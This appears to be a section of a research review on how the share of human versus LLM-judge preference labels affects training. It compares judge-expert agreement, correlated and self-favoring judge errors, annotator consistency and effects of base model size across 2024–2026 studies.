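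Four studies from 2026 compare current judges with experts. In *SycoEval-EM*, two physicians and a panel of three language models decided whether a model had given in to a simulated emergency patient. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, 25 physicians and 12 language models chose between clinical options in 50 cases designed to reveal their values. In *The Alien Space of Science*, experts compared pairs of research reports, and in *What Users Cannot See*, experts rated replies to people seeking emotional support.

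| Question | Experts with each other | Language models with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model give in to the patient? | κ = 0.94 | κ = 0.94 and 0.96 |
| Which clinical option is best? | 38–82% | 28–76% |
| Which research report is better? | 58% | 68% |
| Does the reply soothe, reframe or endorse? | κ = 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 | κ = 0.63–0.72 |

The first two rows are both medical but are near opposite extremes, so there is no reason to expect a single curve for medical data. When the criterion is concrete, a judge makes few errors for human labels to correct. When values conflict, much disagreement remains, but there is no single human answer for the curve to approach. More physician labels would move the model toward the majority view of whichever physicians the developer hired.

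The research comparison used only ten pairs, and the 95% interval for the judge's 68% is 54% to 80%, so the result does not establish that the judge beat the experts. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found something similar on more cases: a jury of language models matched the original expert panels better than a second human panel did. The rank correlations on diagnosis were 0.68 for the jury and 0.60 for the second panel, but the second panel rescored only 30 cases, while the jury scored 300.

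Agreement also depends on which reference the judge is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one study it covers, a judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items but the majority of experts on only 51%. Agreement varies by criterion too. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. In law, *AppellateGen* (2026) reports correlations with four legal experts on 50 cases, ranging from 0.45 for consistency with the facts to 0.77 for consistency with the verdict.

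### Whether the judge's errors follow a pattern

Judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), pairs of judges chose the same response 77% of the time when each read the items once. Two equally accurate judges with independent errors would each need 87% accuracy to agree that often, and most judges are less accurate than that. At 75% accuracy, they would agree only 62.5% of the time. Shared errors are a natural explanation for the higher agreement, and adding labels from a second judge would not remove them.

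The remaining 23% is still large. A judge with 75% accuracy mislabels 25% of pairs, so switching to an equally accurate one can change almost as many labels as the first judge got wrong. Human labels would then correct different mistakes.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a set of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, provides more direct evidence. A single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences was more accurate than a majority vote of eight judges. The human labels therefore contained a pattern that the eight judges had missed but a small model could learn.

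Some patterns come from the judge rather than the task. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of models judged one another's responses. Each family favored its own responses by 3.4 to 8.4 points compared with how the other families judged them. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed 55.4% of verdicts. Random errors cannot explain this, because a judge that picks a response with probability p each time reverses its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), at most 50%. A developer can cancel a preference for the first or second position by having the judge compare each pair in both orders, but the preference for the judge's own family would remain.

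In medicine, judges can all err in the same direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared two clinicians and four judges on whether models had responded appropriately when facts were missing. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. The two clinicians agreed only moderately (κ = 0.47), so the apparent value of human labels would depend on which clinician supplied them.

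Tamber and colleagues give the best indication of how quickly a model can learn what a judge lacks. They had three small models predict which of two messages people would prefer when one or both might reveal private information. The models were right 43% to 52% of the time before training and 77% to 83% after training on human annotations of 1,150 pairs. Two annotators agreed 78% of the time. The comparison with annotators is loose because the test used several annotators per pair and counted ties. They also trained on only one amount of human data, so we don't know how much of the gain 100 pairs would have brought.

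Larger models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Four frontier judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the researchers' labels for privacy leaks at an average κ of 0.45, compared with 0.62 for the majority vote of crowdworkers. When the judges also saw people's annotations of the other response to the same prompt, their average rose to 0.54. The test had only 60 responses, so each judge's κ has a standard error of about 0.1. The improvement suggests that some errors came from not knowing which disclosures people would mind, and that a few human labels on a related response can supply this information.

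### How people produced the labels

Sources of human labels differ from one another as much as people differ from judges. Wu asked 50 crowdworkers to compare pairs from HH-RLHF, and their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. When giving scores, every judge that He, Zhao and colleagues tested did better than that on helpfulness and harmlessness, although on a different sample of pairs. Replacing a good judge's labels with new ones from workers like these would probably lower accuracy on HH-RLHF's test set, so the replacement curve would slope downward.

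Wu also tested how firmly the workers held their preferences. On a fifth of the trials, the screen that asked workers to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of these swaps and often wrote reasons for preferring the rejected response. Inattention could explain some of this, but labels from inattentive workers also end up in training data.

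Experts can be far more consistent than lay raters. In *What Users Cannot See*, lay raters agreed with each other at κ = 0.27 for soothing, 0.26 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsing, compared with 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 for experts. Two language models agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 to 0.72, though averaging raises these scores by removing some of each expert's noise. Crowd labels could therefore do worse than judge labels here if the goal is to match experts. When the goal is to please users, though, lay disagreement may reflect real differences in what people find comforting, which expert labels would hide.

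The labeling procedure affects agreement too. Tamber and colleagues kept only pairs on which most of three language models agreed about the better response, which probably removed many close calls. After giving a first answer, annotators also saw a machine-written comparison and could revise their answer. Both steps could raise the 78% agreement above what a developer would get with ordinary pairs and no assistance. The treatment of ties matters even more. *MindTailor* (2026) cites 63% agreement between people when ties count as a possible answer and 81% when they are left out, a larger gap than most of those between tasks.

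A curve plotted only against the human share doesn't show who labeled the data, what instructions they had, or how many people labeled each pair.

### What the model can already do

The starting ability of the trained model changes the early part of the curve, as Qwen's early decline on summarization showed.

In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models of different sizes and families on pairs labeled by the same judge. They compared ordinary training with a curriculum that moves from easy pairs to hard ones. The experiment used no human labels, but it shows how the benefit of better training data varies with the model. Each cell gives the win rate over the model's untrained version, first with ordinary training and then with the curriculum.

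| Base model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 83% → 92% | 86% → 93% | 80% → 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% → 93% | 90% → 95% | 85% → 92% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 91% → 96% | 93% → 97% | 90% → 95% |

When converted to differences in Bradley–Terry scores, the gains from good data are 0.6 to 0.9 for the smallest model and 0.7 to 0.9 for the largest, so they show no sign of declining with model size. The gains in win rate do shrink, from 7–9 points for the smallest model to 4–5 for the largest, but win rates cannot exceed 100%, and it takes a bigger improvement to go from 91% to 96% than from 81% to 86%. Experiments that compare human shares across models should make the same conversion before concluding that strong models need fewer human labels.

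People may also find labeling harder as the model improves. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained simulated walkers to stand, walk and run. For each task, one policy learned from people's comparisons of its movements and another from labels computed with the task's true reward. Fifty people labeled each pair, and each policy received 1,000 labels in ten rounds. The table shows each policy's performance relative to one trained directly on the true reward.

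| Training period and labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| While labeling continued, human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| While labeling continued, computed | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round, human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round, computed | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The two kinds of labels worked about equally well at first, but after the last round, human labels were behind by 0.07 to 0.35, depending on the task. Metcalf and colleagues think people had difficulty choosing between movements that were both close to the target. The computed labels are correct by definition, so they are not comparable to a language model's. But people could have the same difficulty when they compare language model responses. HH-RLHF and TL;DR contain responses from models that are now several years old, and people may be less able to tell apart two responses from a current model.

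### What a stronger judge would change

A stronger judge raises the start of the curve, and its remaining errors are probably on harder pairs. Lin and colleagues used a summarization dataset in which annotators had rated their confidence from 1 to 9. Llama-3.3-70B's labels became less accurate as the annotators' confidence fell. A reward model trained on judge labels showed the same decline.

This matters because, in pooled training, the judge's errors on pairs that divide people take a larger human share to correct, and correcting them adds less to measured accuracy. If the judge chooses response A 40% of the time, a human share above 20% reverses its ranking when 90% of people prefer A, but the share must exceed 67% when only 55% do. In the second case, correcting the ranking raises expected accuracy only from 45% to 55%. With a better judge, the curve could therefore look saturated earlier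 even though the true saturation point had moved to a higher human share.

This assumes the judge gets the clear cases right. A judge with a consistent bias, such as excessive leniency, can be wrong even where people are nearly unanimous, and a modest share of human labels would then bring a visible gain. Developers can check for this by taking the cases where the judge disagrees with people and sorting them by how divided the people were.

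The judge in the best-known experiment on selecting pairs is also unlikely to represent current ones. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o for RLTHF's main results. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), GPT-4o's verdicts on pairs of research proposals stayed the same in only 45% of comparisons when the order of the proposals changed, compared with 71% to 93% for ten other judges. In another test, RLTHF started from a weaker judge and reached nearly the same accuracy. This is some evidence that the method works with different judges, but both runs used altered human labels.

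### Which changes have been tested

Few preference experiments vary the amount of human labeling along with anything else. The table lists the closest ones.

| What changed | Closest experiment | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | RLTHF, with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Chosen pairs and altered human labels |
| Base model | Banerjee and colleagues, with three models | Human and synthetic pairs had different text |
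| Model size | Pseudo-labels with Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B | Different model families and labeled shares |
| Source of human labels | Banerjee and colleagues, with HelpSteer3 and Reddit scores | The responses differed as well as the labels |
| Domain of the test | Ashok and May | Fact verification, not preferences |

None of these experiments uses two different judges to trace a replacement curve for preference labels on randomly chosen pairs. None compares two sizes of the same model at the same human shares, and none has both crowdworkers and experts label the same training pairs. The largest gap may be in the last row. Ashok and May's early plateau disappeared when they tested on a different dataset, and no one has checked whether the same happens with preference data.

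Results from other tests of unfamiliar domains are mixed. Tamber and colleagues' policies improved on two privacy benchmarks not used in training, although language models labeled those benchmarks. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), adding a training signal based on people's written critiques from HelpSteer3 improved results on all seven benchmarks, most of them from other sources. By contrast, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that call for different kinds of responses, and the best model chose the right response only 49% of the time. Human labels that teach a model to avoid an error may carry over better than labels that teach it one group's tastes.

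The available datasets limit these conclusions. Most measured curves for preference data use HH-RLHF or TL;DR, whose labels come from crowdworkers or contractors judging dialogue and Reddit summaries. Most trained models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. In several experiments, the labels counted as human came from random flips, a larger language model or a reward model. Such labels are usually more consistent than people's, so the curves probably rise faster and end higher than they would with real annotators.

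### Shape, order of methods and percentages

The general shape of the curve is the feature most likely to carry over, because it follows from how training uses labels. Wu's two reward models differed 23-fold in size, and their curves for flipped labels had similar shapes but reached their half-way points at different percentages.

Even the curve's shape depends on whether the judge's errors are random or systematic, so a developer would need to know which kind their judge makes before relying on a curve measured elsewhere.

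The ranking of methods may carry over when the differences are large. Lin and colleagues' curriculum had the highest win rate in all nine combinations of model and task, but the ranking of the other methods often changed. When those methods used the same set of pairs as the curriculum, most of its lead disappeared, so the pairs mattered more than the method for ordering them. Tamber and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained three small models with three sources of reward. A judge with human annotations in its prompt gave the best results on every model. A reward model trained on the annotations beat a simple text-matching rule on two models and lost to it on the third.

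In both papers, the researchers' own method won, and they had presumably developed it on these or similar tasks. An older comparison has less of this problem because it concerns only the source of the labels. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), across several model families, policies trained on labels from a 125-million-parameter model scored higher than policies trained on human labels. However, a reward model scored the policies, so people might have ranked them differently.

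Specific percentages are the least likely to carry over, because a small change in the judge can shift them considerably. In the earlier example of a 60% threshold, 70% of people preferred response A and the judge picked it 20% of the time. A better judge that picked A 40% of the time would lower the threshold to 33%, and one that picked A 45% of the time would lower it to 20%.

Whether the share or the number of human labels carries over to another task also depends on the method. Pooled training needs a certain share of human labels, while methods that estimate the judge's bias depend mainly on the number. If 2,000 human labels are enough to estimate the bias on 20,000 pairs, about the same number should be enough for 200,000 similar pairs, although the human share falls from 10% to 1%.
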